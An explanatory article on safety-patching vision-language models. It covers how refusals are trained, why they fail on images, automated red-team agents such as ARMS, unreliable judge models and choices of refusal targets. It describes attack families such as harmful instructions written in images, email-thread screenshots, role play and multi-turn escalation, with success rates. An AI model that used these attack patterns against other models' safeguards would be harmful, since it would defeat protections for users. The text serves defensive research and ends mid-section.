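# Safety patching of vision-language models with red-team inputs and refusals

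## Vision-language models, refusals and safety patches

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read scanned documents, ask questions about charts, or get descriptions of photographs they cannot see. Some models also return coordinates, which another program can use to click a button or guide a robot's arm. Developers train the models to decline harmful requests, but some inputs still produce harmful answers. When testers find such an input, the developer can apply a safety patch, an update that trains the model further on that input paired with the response it should have given.

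### How the model turns an image into text

A vision-language model usually consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model connected in sequence. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with a simple version of this design.

The encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a feature vector, a list of numbers, for each. LLaVA uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The language model takes a different kind of vector as input, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), so a projector converts the encoder's vectors into that kind. In the original LLaVA, the projector is a single matrix W. If Z holds the encoder's features for an image, then H = WZ holds the visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as word vectors. Later versions replace the matrix with a small neural network.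 The visual tokens go before the user's words, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, and the language model predicts its answer one token at a time from the whole sequence.

*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes LLaVA's two-stage training. The developers first train only the projector on captioned images, keeping the encoder and language model frozen. They then train the projector and language model together on images with questions and answers.

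The language model produces all the refusals. It receives a typed word as a vector that appeared many times in its training, but it receives a photograph of the same word as a sequence of vectors projected from image features. Even if the model extracts the same meaning from both, a refusal habit learned on typed words won't necessarily carry over to photographed ones.

### How a model learns to refuse

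A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a task that does not favour refusing. It learns to refuse during post-training, when developers shape it into an assistant. Part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce good responses written by people or other models, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers usually also train the model on preferences.

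*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one such pipeline at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot and at each turn picked the more harmful of two possible replies. The researchers did not tell them what "harmful" meant. The researchers then trained a second model, the preference model, to predict the workers' choices and so give any reply a harmlessness score. Reinforcement learning adjusted the chatbot until its replies scored higher. Because a chatbot can be perfectly harmless by being useless, the researchers also trained the preference model to score helpfulness. This was meant to guard against over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests.

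Safety patching makes a vision-language model more likely to refuse inputs that resemble the training examples. Developers have to test the model to find out how similar an input must be.

### Why a refusal learned on text may not fire on an image

One reason is that training a language model to handle images can weaken its existing refusals, even when the prompt contains no image. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave text-only harmful instructions to several vision-language models and to the language models they were built on. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of the plain instructions, but MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, complied with 19%. LLaVA-v1.5-7B complied with 6.5%, compared with 3.3% for its underlying language model, and removing training examples that a classifier had flagged as harmful lowered its rate only to 5.8%. This weakening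 is probably avoidable, since OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, refused disallowed text as reliably as the underlying language model.

The other reason is mismatched generalisation, a term from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining is far broader than safety training, so a model gains abilities that its safety training never covered. An input that relies on one of those abilities gets a competent answer and no refusal. The paper's clearest example used harmful requests written in a character encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them and gave a harmful answer 3% of the time. GPT-4, the stronger model, could read them but lacked the matching refusals, and it gave a harmful answer 34% of the time.

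Wei and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis with only "indirect confirmation", since they could not inspect the training of the commercial models they attacked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same idea as overfitting, where safety training uses relatively little data and the model overfits to the patterns in it.

Vision-language models learn to read writing in photographs from their visual training, but most of their refusal training consists of typed requests, so their refusals may not carry over to instructions shown in images. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B on text-only safety examples, and its compliance with typed harmful instructions fell from 6.5% to zero. When the harmful instruction appeared as writing inside a picture, compliance fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%. Fine-tuning on VLGuard, their own safety dataset of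 images with text, reduced that figure to zero. This is good evidence that refusals learned from text do not automatically extend to images, at least in one small open model, although the two training sets differed in more than the presence of pictures.

The same thing can happen on the output side. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, posed 15,401 harmful requests to five recent models in two forms, asking either for an answer in words or for a point or box drawn on the image. On requests involving direct harm, the models refused 63% of the time in words and 19% of the time when asked to point. The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on safety examples in question-and-answer form only. Its refusals in words rose from 78.0% to 86.5%, while its refusals to draw a box fell from 9.7% to 1.8%. So far this fits the hypothesis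 nicely. But training on box requests alone raised refusals in both forms, to above 94%, and a simple story about narrow safety data does not predict transfer in one direction only. (The box-only mixture also held 100 refusals against 20, which may account for some of the difference.)

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, by Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, reports related failures when a request keeps its meaning but is spread over several turns or images, or is translated. It now seems well established that safety often fails to carry over when the form of a request changes. The most likely explanation is that safety data includes too few examples of these other forms, and the most direct evidence for this comes from experiments that retrained small open models.

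### The vocabulary of testing

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, by hand or with automated tools. Ganguli and colleagues also use the word for fixing the model afterward, while *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) treats fine-tuning as a step that can follow a red-team evaluation. The narrower meaning is more useful here because a successful search can be followed by a poor fix.

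An adversarial input is an image, a text or a pair of both, built to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Many papers call this a "jailbreak". Some adversarial images contain perturbations, which are tiny computed changes to the pixels, while others are ordinary pictures that anyone could make. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack family as the candidate inputs that derive from one seed strategy or template. For example, pictures that show harmful instructions as writing make up one family. The borders between families are partly a matter of convention, and Shi and colleagues base their method on the guess that successful attacks from different families share reusable parts.

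The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce harmful output. Researchers usually use a judge model or a simpler automatic check to classify output as harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight such evaluators to the same responses from two text-only models under the same attack. Depending on the evaluator, the success rate for a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One classifier flagged refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. Changing the cutoff on a single judge's five-point scale lowered the overall rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

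Attack success rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable. Zong and colleagues counted a typed attack as successful whenever the response lacked every phrase on a list of standard refusals. Wei and colleagues read the responses and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate. A response that rambles harmlessly off topic without refusing would therefore count as a successful attack for Zong and colleagues but not for Wei and colleagues.

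### One patch from start to finish

In an invented example, a tester photographs a handwritten note asking how to forge a doctor's certificate to get a week off work, then uploads the photograph and asks the model to answer the question in it. The model explains what to put on the certificate and how to make the signature look right, although it refuses the same question when the tester types it out.

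The tester saves the photograph, the typed text and the model's answer. The answer documents the failure, lets a second person check that it is harmful, and can later serve as an example of what to avoid. Someone then writes the response the model should have given, such as "I can't help forge a medical certificate. If you're unwell, a clinic can issue one, and some employers accept a note you sign yourself."

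The developer then trains the model on the photograph and the typed text, adjusting its weights so that each successive token of the written refusal becomes more probable. Training on one example would do little or would distort the model, so the developer batches it with other discovered inputs and with benign data, meaning harmless requests with helpful answers. For this patch, the benign data ought to include photographs of handwriting, such as a shopping list the user wants typed up. Otherwise the model might learn to refuse photographs of handwriting in general. The developer can freeze the encoder and projector and train only the language model, as Shayegani and colleagues did.

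Then the tester runs the photograph again. If the model refuses, the tester tries other notes, other handwriting and other requests, and checks that the model still types up the shopping list. Attacks that still work go into the next batch.

### From chatbots to images

The method came from work on text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the search for failures by having one language model write test questions for a target chatbot and a classifier pick out the offensive replies. Half a million questions, generated from a one-line prompt, yielded 18,444 failures. The researchers called fixing such failures before release "blue teaming" and mostly left it to future work. Later that year, Ganguli and colleagues published a study in which 324 crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks. Their design included the repair, using choices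 made during the attacks to train the preference model.

Safety patching extended to image inputs in 2023, when OpenAI had testers probe GPT-4V before its general release. Among other problems, they found that early versions drew unfounded conclusions about people in photographs. OpenAI took examples from the red-teaming campaigns, had people review them, paired them with a stock refusal and added them to post-training. This was effectively a safety patch. In internal evaluations afterwards, the model refused every request of this kind. In January 2024, Li, Li and colleagues released 5,200 test items in *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*, with labels for whether a model should answer, answer with caution or refuse. Fine-tuning LLaVA-v1.5 on their data improved its score on the test portion by 10%.

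### Three claims a developer might make

A developer might claim that a finished patch stops the inputs testers found, the attack family those inputs belong to, or attacks nobody has tried yet. Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

To show that the red-team inputs no longer work, testers only need to rerun each one several times, since models usually generate text with some randomness. In the invented case, they would upload the same photograph again, but a model that had only memorised the photograph would also pass.

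Testing a claim about the whole family requires members that were left out of training, meaning new notes that ask for new things. The number of trials matters because even if 100 fresh attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be around 3%. How much the fresh inputs differ from the training data also matters. Shayegani and colleagues label each test set by this distance, as a held-out part of the same dataset, a different dataset, or a whole domain of harm that training left out. Even the last kind keeps the form of the request fixed, so it shows how widely a fix applies within a family but gives little information about an attack built on another idea.

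To test a patched model against unfamiliar attacks, a developer can exclude entire families of attacks from training and then try them on the model. Testers can also attack the patched model and adapt to its responses. Safety training often looks much worse under this kind of testing. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role play. One role-play attack succeeded on 75% of their 32 test prompts against GPT-4 but on none against Claude, which also refused a harmless question in the same role-play format. Yet for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of the other attacks they tried succeeded against Claude.

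Perez and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to stop every attack. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. No finite test can establish that a patch stops all new attacks, so the most a developer can report is who attacked the patched model, with what access and for how long, and how often they succeeded.

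## Finding inputs that break the model and choosing which to train on

Testers need to find inputs that break the model before anyone can write refusals for those inputs. This search also limits the patch, because the model gets no training examples of weaknesses the testers miss.

### The search, step by step

*ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a red-teaming agent that automatically searches for inputs that break vision-language models. GPT-4o plans the attacks, and a library of tools produces the images and text.

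A tester starts an ARMS search by defining the risk, either with one harmful request or with only a written rule, such as the EU AI Act's ban on subliminal manipulation. Given a rule, a language model writes requests that would break it, and a filter removes those that are too similar to each other.

Next, the agent turns a request into a candidate input. It chooses from a library of 17 attack strategies of five kinds: pictures that hide the request in an ordinary-looking document such as an email thread, text redrawn as a diagram or list, conversations that escalate over several turns, inputs that mislead the model's reasoning about image and text together, and distorted images. The agent can apply one strategy on top of another, or combine the picture from one with the text from another.

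ARMS then sends the candidate to the model under test, and a judge model scores the response. In tests based on written rules, only a 5 on a scale of 1 to 5 counts as a success. After a lower score, the agent uses the response and the judge's feedback to revise the candidate or try another strategy. It stops at the first success or after 30 turns, where a turn is either one revision or one query.

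Much of ARMS's success comes from revising its attacks. On 60 requests from StrongReject, a public set of harmful requests, ARMS scored 25% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the second turn, the earliest possible, then 80% by the tenth and 95% by the thirtieth. These are mean harm scores, which Chen and colleagues report as attack success rates. Applying every strategy separately to every request and keeping the best result gave 84%.

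A developer should run the search on the model it means to patch. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking agent at OpenAI against nine models. Attacks that succeeded against one model did not always work when replayed on the other eight. Chen and colleagues collected their training data from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but fine-tuned InternVL3-38B. Their data may therefore include attacks on weaknesses that InternVL3 lacks and miss some of the weaknesses it has.

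### People, fixed test sets and agents

People are probably still the best source of new kinds of attack, but they are slow and expensive. Ganguli and colleagues needed hundreds of crowdworkers for their study. Agents now do better at narrower jobs. Wallace and colleagues tested an attacking agent on scenarios from a 2025 contest in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The attacking agent succeeded in far more scenarios than the human contestants had. But the contest organizers had already chosen the scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that their agent would not consider.

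A fixed benchmark costs little to rerun and gives every model the same questions, so its scores are comparable. It covers only what its makers collected, though, and it cannot adapt to a new model. Chen and colleagues selected 1,020 successful ARMS attacks, 20 for each of 51 risks, as a fixed test. On the EU AI Act portion, the attacks succeeded 48.5% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 75.4% when ARMS attacked that model live. For GPT-4o the order was reversed, with 89.2% on the fixed set and 76.9% live, probably because GPT-4o was one of the models that the attacks had originally beaten. (The fixed and live tests used different requests, so the gaps are only indicative.)

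An agent can produce thousands of attacks fitted to one model, but this can require a lot of computing. Wallace and colleagues used roughly as much computing to train their agent as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. ARMS needs no training, only repeated calls to existing models. On StrongReject, it used an average of 7 turns per request against InternVL3-38B and almost 20 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A more serious problem is that agents tend to produce similar attacks repeatedly.

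### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

An agent rewarded only for success has no incentive to find a second method once the first one works. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this effect with two text models. One learned to attack by reinforcement learning, and the other trained on refusals of the attacks that had worked. Tava converted each attack into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of similar texts, and tracked the average distance between attacks written for the same request.

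Over 24 updates, that distance shrank by 37% to 39% in each of three runs, and the share of near-duplicates rose from under 5% to between 13% and 21%. The attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 81%, so a developer who watched only that rate would have seen steady progress. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes to 63%, so a patch built from the later attacks would mostly have covered that one approach.

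*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that training the defender at the same time delayed the loss of variety in attacks but did not prevent it. Wallace and colleagues had the same problem when their agent faced a single defender, and they reduced it by training against many defenders with different strengths. Another option is to reward attacks for being unlike earlier ones. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), such a reward made attacks more varied, slightly lowered their success on familiar tests and raised it on unfamiliar ones, but training collapsed with some settings. Shi and colleagues have the attacker evolve alongside the model.

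### How ARMS varies its attacks

ARMS controls repetition through the past attacks it shows its attacker, since it does not retrain the attacker. Its memory is a grid with a row for each risk category and a column for each strategy. Each cell D[c, s] holds the record of the highest-scoring attack so far on risk c with main strategy s. However often a strategy succeeds against one risk, it fills only one cell in that row, so it cannot displace other strategies.

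Before each new request, ARMS decides at random whether to consult this memory. The probability of ignoring it on the i-th request is

ε_i = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · exp(−λ(i − 1)).

Chen and colleagues set ε_max to 1, ε_min to 0.1 and λ to 1. ARMS therefore always ignores the memory on the first request, then does so with a probability of 43% on the second, 22% on the third and 14% on the fourth, levelling off near 10%. When it ignores the memory, the agent plans from scratch, which keeps it from basing every later attack on one early success. Otherwise it retrieves the three stored attacks whose risk category and request are most similar to the current ones. The exploratory phase is very short for a run of 60 requests, so the grid and the 10% floor probably provide most of the lasting protection against repetition.

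The memory also makes attacks more successful. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on StrongReject, the score fell from 95.2% to 86.0% when ARMS always ignored its memory, and to 89.4% when it retrieved zero stored attacks. These two settings should be equivalent, so the gap between them roughly indicates the noise. Chen and colleagues did not report how these changes affected diversity.

ARMS produced more diverse attacks than three other methods. The diversity score for two attacks x and y is 1 − cos(CLIP(x), CLIP(y)), where CLIP supplies the embeddings. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so higher scores mean more diversity. Averaged over pairs of attacks, ARMS scored 0.423, compared with 0.294 for SI-Attack, which shuffles images and text; 0.216 for X-Teaming, a text-only system that attacks over several turns; and 0.205 for FigStep, which reuses one picture format.

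Part of ARMS's lead over X-Teaming may come from the format, since the diversity formula uses joined image and text embeddings for ARMS but only text embeddings for X-Teaming. According to *TreeTeaming* (2026), the field has no established way to measure diversity across text and images together. ARMS looks less diverse when its attacks are counted by strategy. Chen and colleagues used the agent to build ARMS-Bench, a set of 30,000 attacks. Email threads make up 25% of the set and the four most common strategies make up 67%, while the three rarest account for 62 attacks in total.

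### Turning finds into training data

The success threshold determines which red-team inputs count as breaking the model, and a threshold that suits a benchmark can be too strict for choosing what to train a patch on. When GPT-4o graded Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses to the EU AI Act requests, 76.9% scored 5 and 93.9% scored at least 4. The model usually should not have given a response that scores 4 either, so a developer who keeps only the 5s discards useful examples. Lowering the threshold brings in more borderline cases, which people then have to review.

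The developer also has to check that the response engages with the harmful request. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, had people rate five models' responses to prompts that are harmful only when image and text combine. In 38 cases the model had clearly misread the image. Of those responses, 25 were safe but useless, 4 were safe and useful, and 9 were unsafe, in some cases because the model recommended a different dangerous act from the one the user asked about. A tester should count a useless answer of this kind as neither a successful attack nor a sign of resistance, since a later version that reads the image correctly might comply.

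Wallace and colleagues also filter the attacks. They reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer gives the user nothing new. They also reject attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation.

Near-duplicates make a data set look larger than it is. To reduce them, Chen and colleagues drew an equal number of attacks from each risk category, grouped the attacks within each category by embedding similarity, and sampled evenly across the groups. This balanced the risk categories but not the attack strategies. To balance both, a developer would first have to find more attacks that use the rare strategies, since ARMS-Bench has only 13 examples of its rarest one.

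### Keeping whole families for the test

The developer has to keep some of the inputs that break the model out of training in order to test the patch on them. Suppose testers have found 100 such inputs, 25 each of email screenshots, flowcharts, comic strips and distorted photographs. The developer picks 20 at random for the test and trains on the other 80, so all four types almost certainly appear in both sets. If the patched model fails on 1 of the 20 test inputs, the attack success rate is 5%.

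If the developer instead trains on the first three families and tests on the 25 distorted photographs, and the model fails on 15, the attack success rate is 60%. Both figures are accurate, but the 5% applies to inputs that closely resemble the training data, and a developer who presents it as resistance to new attacks is badly overstating what the patch does. Near-duplicates make the results of a random split look even better, because some test pictures are then almost copies of training pictures.

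One held-out attack family is a small sample of the attacks that might be used against a model. A developer can hold out each family in turn, but this takes several training runs. The developer should probably train the released version on all the families, and will then need newly discovered attacks to test it.

Family labels can also mislead, because ARMS files each attack under its most effective strategy even when the attack combines two. The training data may therefore contain attacks similar to those in a held-out family. ARMS also includes a shuffling strategy adapted from SI-Attack, so when Chen and colleagues trained a model on ARMS-Bench and tested it on SI-Attack, the training pool already included that family.

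For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of their agent's attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one data set from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding, where a model works on software with tools. The coding hold-out is the most demanding change of setting, but its attacks could still rely on ideas that appeared in training.

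### When the judge is wrong

The search and the selection both depend on the judge model. With GPT-4o as both target and judge, ARMS succeeded on 76.9% of the EU AI Act requests. When Chen and colleagues replaced the judge with o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the figure rose to 100%. On StrongReject, the same replacement lowered the score from 93.1% to 90.4%.

The two judges differed far less when they graded a fixed set of responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, giving the top score to 76.9% and 78.5% of them. In the live search, the judge also guides the agent and decides when it stops. Chen and colleagues think that o3-mini gave the agent better guidance. Repeated queries may instead have given the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge mistakes 5% of safe responses for unsafe ones and its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of misjudging at least one of ten safe responses.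 In a check of 50 EU AI Act cases, o3-mini matched human scores exactly 90% of the time and GPT-4o 82%. This favours the first explanation, but settling the question would require human labels for the run that reached 100%.

Repeated sampling has misled judges in tests of text models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels of the models' responses. In one comparison of attacks, the one that tries up to 10,000 variants of each request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives.

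A false positive adds an input that did not break the model to the training set. If the request was harmful and the model had already refused it, training on another refusal does little damage, though it wastes a place in the set and inflates the count of failures. But if the request was harmless, the developer trains the model to refuse it. This could happen often. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), automated judges flagged 352 of 1,435 responses to harmless prompts, about 7.8 times as many as people found harmful, and tended to react to sensitive vocabulary.

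A false negative leaves a real failure out of the training set. If the developer tests the patch with the same judge, the test will probably miss similar failures. A developer who trains the model on responses the judge marked safe could even teach it harmful answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. A search can therefore yield too few finance examples even if it starts with equal numbers of requests for each risk.

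Noe and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash, used as judges without a reference answer, detected only 24% to 34% of the unsafe responses in a set of 400, doing somewhat better when given the image. With both the image and a reference answer, Gemini detected 48% and GPT-4o 70%, but only 30% of the responses GPT-4o flagged were unsafe, partly because it gave safe replies lower scores for being curt. GPT-4o also rated GPT-5's responses 0.85 points higher than people did on the five-point scale, its largest overestimate for any of the five models. This is a reason to choose a judge from a different developer than the model under test.

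Other studies are more encouraging. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that handle sound and images, the majority vote of five judges matched the human consensus on 92.2% of 500 responses. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports agreement above 92% on 1,280 samples in ten languages.

The choice of responses probably explains much of the difference. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only responses that another judge had already flagged, which excluded the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. On a balanced selection of these responses, four specialised judges did little better than chance on average, and for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. An automated search also gives the developer flagged responses, so the pessimistic figures are probably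 the better guide for selecting training data, although they come from text models.

The same study found that results became more reliable when researchers collected several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Developers can also have people check a random sample of responses. The sample should include some that the judge passed as safe, because reviewing only flagged responses can't reveal harmful ones the judge missed.

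## Writing the response the model should give

After testers find an input that elicits an unsafe response, someone has to write the response the model should have given, as the target for fine-tuning. Several kinds of target will stop the original attack. They differ mainly in how they affect the model's responses to requests outside the training data.

### Five targets for one photograph

Suppose a tester uploads a photograph of a resident's parking permit on a neighbour's windscreen and types "How can I make one of these?" The typed question is harmless by itself, but the model replies with advice on copying the permit. The developer could use any of these targets:

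| Target | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Refusal that names the problem in the image | "That's a parking permit issued by the council. Copying it would be forgery, so I can't help." |
| Reasoned refusal citing a policy | "The photo shows an official permit with a seal and serial number, and the question asks how to make one. The fraud policy rules out instructions for copying official documents, so I can't explain this." |
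| Partial safe answer | "I can't help copy this permit, but you can apply for your own. Councils usually ask for proof of address and the car's registration, and many sell day permits for visitors." |
| Preferred/rejected pair | Preferred: any response above. Rejected: the model's original advice on copying the permit. |

The first four formats work with supervised fine-tuning. The pair is for preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Models that return coordinates may need another format, such as the refusals with placeholder coordinates in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

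A stock refusal is easy to write and check. But it doesn't refer to anything in the picture, so the model can learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever it sees an official-looking document.

### What a reason adds

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoT*, fine-tuned four small vision-language models on the same set of about 2,000 unsafe inputs, changing only the target response. One version used stock refusals. A second put a template sentence naming the risk category before the refusal, and a third replaced that sentence with an explanation written by a model that had seen the image. All three versions included an equal number of ordinary requests.

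The researchers then tested the models on MSSBench, which pairs each harmless question with one safe picture and one unsafe picture. A question about texting a friend becomes unsafe if the picture shows that the user is driving. After training on stock refusals, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision refused 99.7% of the unsafe cases but answered only 0.25% of the safe ones. With the template, it refused 51.7% of the unsafe cases and answered 67.0% of the safe ones. With image-specific explanations, it refused 66.3% and answered 74.5%.

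Image-specific explanations gave the best overall accuracy in three of the four models. But the models other than Llama refused fewer than half of the unsafe cases with these explanations, compared with at least three quarters with the template. Including a reason helps the model keep answering harmless questions, but a more detailed reason doesn't always help it recognize unsafe cases.

In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on VLGuard, the dataset by Zong and colleagues. Most of its 2,000 unsafe examples have short refusals as targets. The researchers used a large model, InternVL2.5-78B, to replace these with responses that analyse the image, explain why the request is harmful and then say something safe. They call training on the original targets VLGuard-P and training on the new ones VLGuard-R.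 Both keep the same 1,000 benign examples.

VLGuard-P and VLGuard-R both almost eliminated successful FigStep attacks, which present harmful instructions as text in images. Across three general benchmarks, Qwen2-VL-7B's average accuracy fell from 57.5% to 46.3% with VLGuard-P, but only to 54.7% with VLGuard-R. For InternVL2.5-8B, the two versions differed by only half a point.

### Reasoning across two images

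Ding and colleagues thought VLGuard's inputs were too simple to teach much reasoning, since the danger is usually visible in a single picture. They built a dataset, MIS (Multi-Image Safety), in which each question comes with two pictures and the harm can lie in the connection between them. For example, pictures of a camera and a bedroom can together suggest secret filming.

Language models drafted the questions, an image generator made the pictures, and human experts and GPT-4o filtered the results. About 4,000 examples whose wording still revealed harmful intent became the training set. The 2,185 test examples have neutral wording. Of these, 1,675 (MIS-easy) include a picture of something plainly harmful, and 510 (MIS-hard) contain only innocent-looking pictures. For MIS-real, the researchers rebuilt 100 test examples with real images.

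InternVL2.5-78B wrote the training targets. Its prompt described the question as harmful and included instructions to analyse the pictures, explain the danger and finish with a safe response, without flatly refusing or giving any general tips on carrying out the request. The resulting targets are quite long. When a test question paired pictures of a lit candle and a burning room, a model trained on these targets described both pictures, warned about the fire risk and advised the user to leave the building and call the emergency services.

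The researchers added 500 ordinary questions, 11% of the final mixture, and called the whole recipe MIRage. MIRage reduced the attack success rate against InternVL2.5-8B from 80.1% to 0.2% on MIS-easy, from 84.5% to 0.2% on MIS-hard and from 76% to zero on MIS-real. GPT-4o, which did not receive this training, had rates of 46.2% on MIS-easy and 65.3% on MIS-hard.

The training and test questions came from the same pipeline, so the near-zero rates are weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. Results on other test sets are more informative. On SIUO, a set of harmless-looking inputs that call for a cautious answer, the share of safe responses rose from 24.9% to 71.3%, compared with 64.2% for VLGuard-R. On JailbreakV, which covers several attack types, the attack success rate fell from 18.6% to 3.2%.

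Average accuracy on five general benchmarks rose from 60.47% to 61.30%. Without the 500 ordinary questions it was 60.53%, so almost all of the gain depended on them. Three other models gained between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points with the full recipe. Unlike most safety fine-tuning, training on the reasoned targets doesn't seem to reduce general ability, but there is little sign that it improves it.

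To isolate the effect of the targets, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with "I'm sorry" and trained on the same inputs again. The new version blocked every attack in the MIS test set, and its general accuracy was 59.86%. It did much worse on the safe half of MSSBench, as these results for InternVL2.5-8B show:

| Training | Correct with safe pictures | Correct with unsafe pictures | Average |
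|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 3.0% | 51.3% |
| VLGuard-P (short refusals) | 63.3% | 60.3% | 61.8% |
| VLGuard-R (reasoned) | 88.3% | 35.4% | 61.9% |
| MIRage, "I'm sorry" targets | 43.7% | 72.7% | 58.2% |
| MIRage, reasoned targets | 87.7% | 40.0% | 63.8% |

The averages vary much less than the two columns they combine. Reasoned targets mostly made the model more willing to answer, and made it only slightly better at telling safe pictures from unsafe ones. The benchmark marks a helpful answer as wrong if it adds a warning, so it somewhat understates how often the MIRage model helped. Attack success rates alone would give a developer no reason to prefer reasoned targets.

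### Citing a policy

A reasoned refusal can also cite a written rule. *MSR-Align* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy document for each of 20 risk categories. Its target responses point out what matters in the image, cite a rule and then give the decision. In one example, the user uploads a street photograph and asks for everything about the person in it. The target response cites a privacy rule against unsolicited profiling and declines.

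Three small models trained on this data gave safe responses 93% to 99% of the time on three benchmarks, compared with 55% to 75% after training on two older datasets. But the datasets contain different inputs, and some of MSR-Align's come from BeaverTails-V, which is also one of the benchmarks, so the comparison can't show how much the citations contributed. The clearest advantage of the citations is that a reviewer can check each target against the rule it cites, but some targets go out of date when the policy changes.

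### Answering the safe part

The best evidence on partial safe answers comes from OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues trained two versions of a reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. One learned either to comply or to refuse, while the other learned to choose between a full answer, high-level help without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives.

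The second version began with supervised fine-tuning on examples of these responses, followed by reinforcement learning with the reward r = h · s, where h is a helpfulness score and s a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Useful alternatives count toward h, as do direct answers. In the parking example, advice on copying the permit might score h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of zero. A stock refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would receive 0.1, and an explanation of how to apply for a permit might receive 0.6.

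Outside reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model 30% of the time; the rest were ties. The share of clearly unsafe responses fell by a third. Automated graders found the largest safety gains on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. They also found slightly more failures on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think these were mostly less severe.

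Models seem to do worse at this when the dangerous material is in an image. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) asked 18 models to describe pictures that contained a written harmful instruction. A good response would describe the picture and warn about the instruction without repeating it. GPT-5-Nano did best, meeting this standard 12.9% of the time. GPT-5 met it only 2.2% of the time, even though OpenAI had trained it with safe completions. The standard is strict, since repeating a harmful question is much less dangerous than answering it, and the tested models are now at least a year old. Still, the result suggests that a developer who wants partial safe answers about images should include images in the training examples.

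A short refusal with a reason is probably enough for openly malicious requests. A partial answer is more useful when an honest user might have asked the same thing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a middle course by keeping the refusal and adding an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Stock refusals have another weakness, which Qi, Panda and colleagues call shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in a response.

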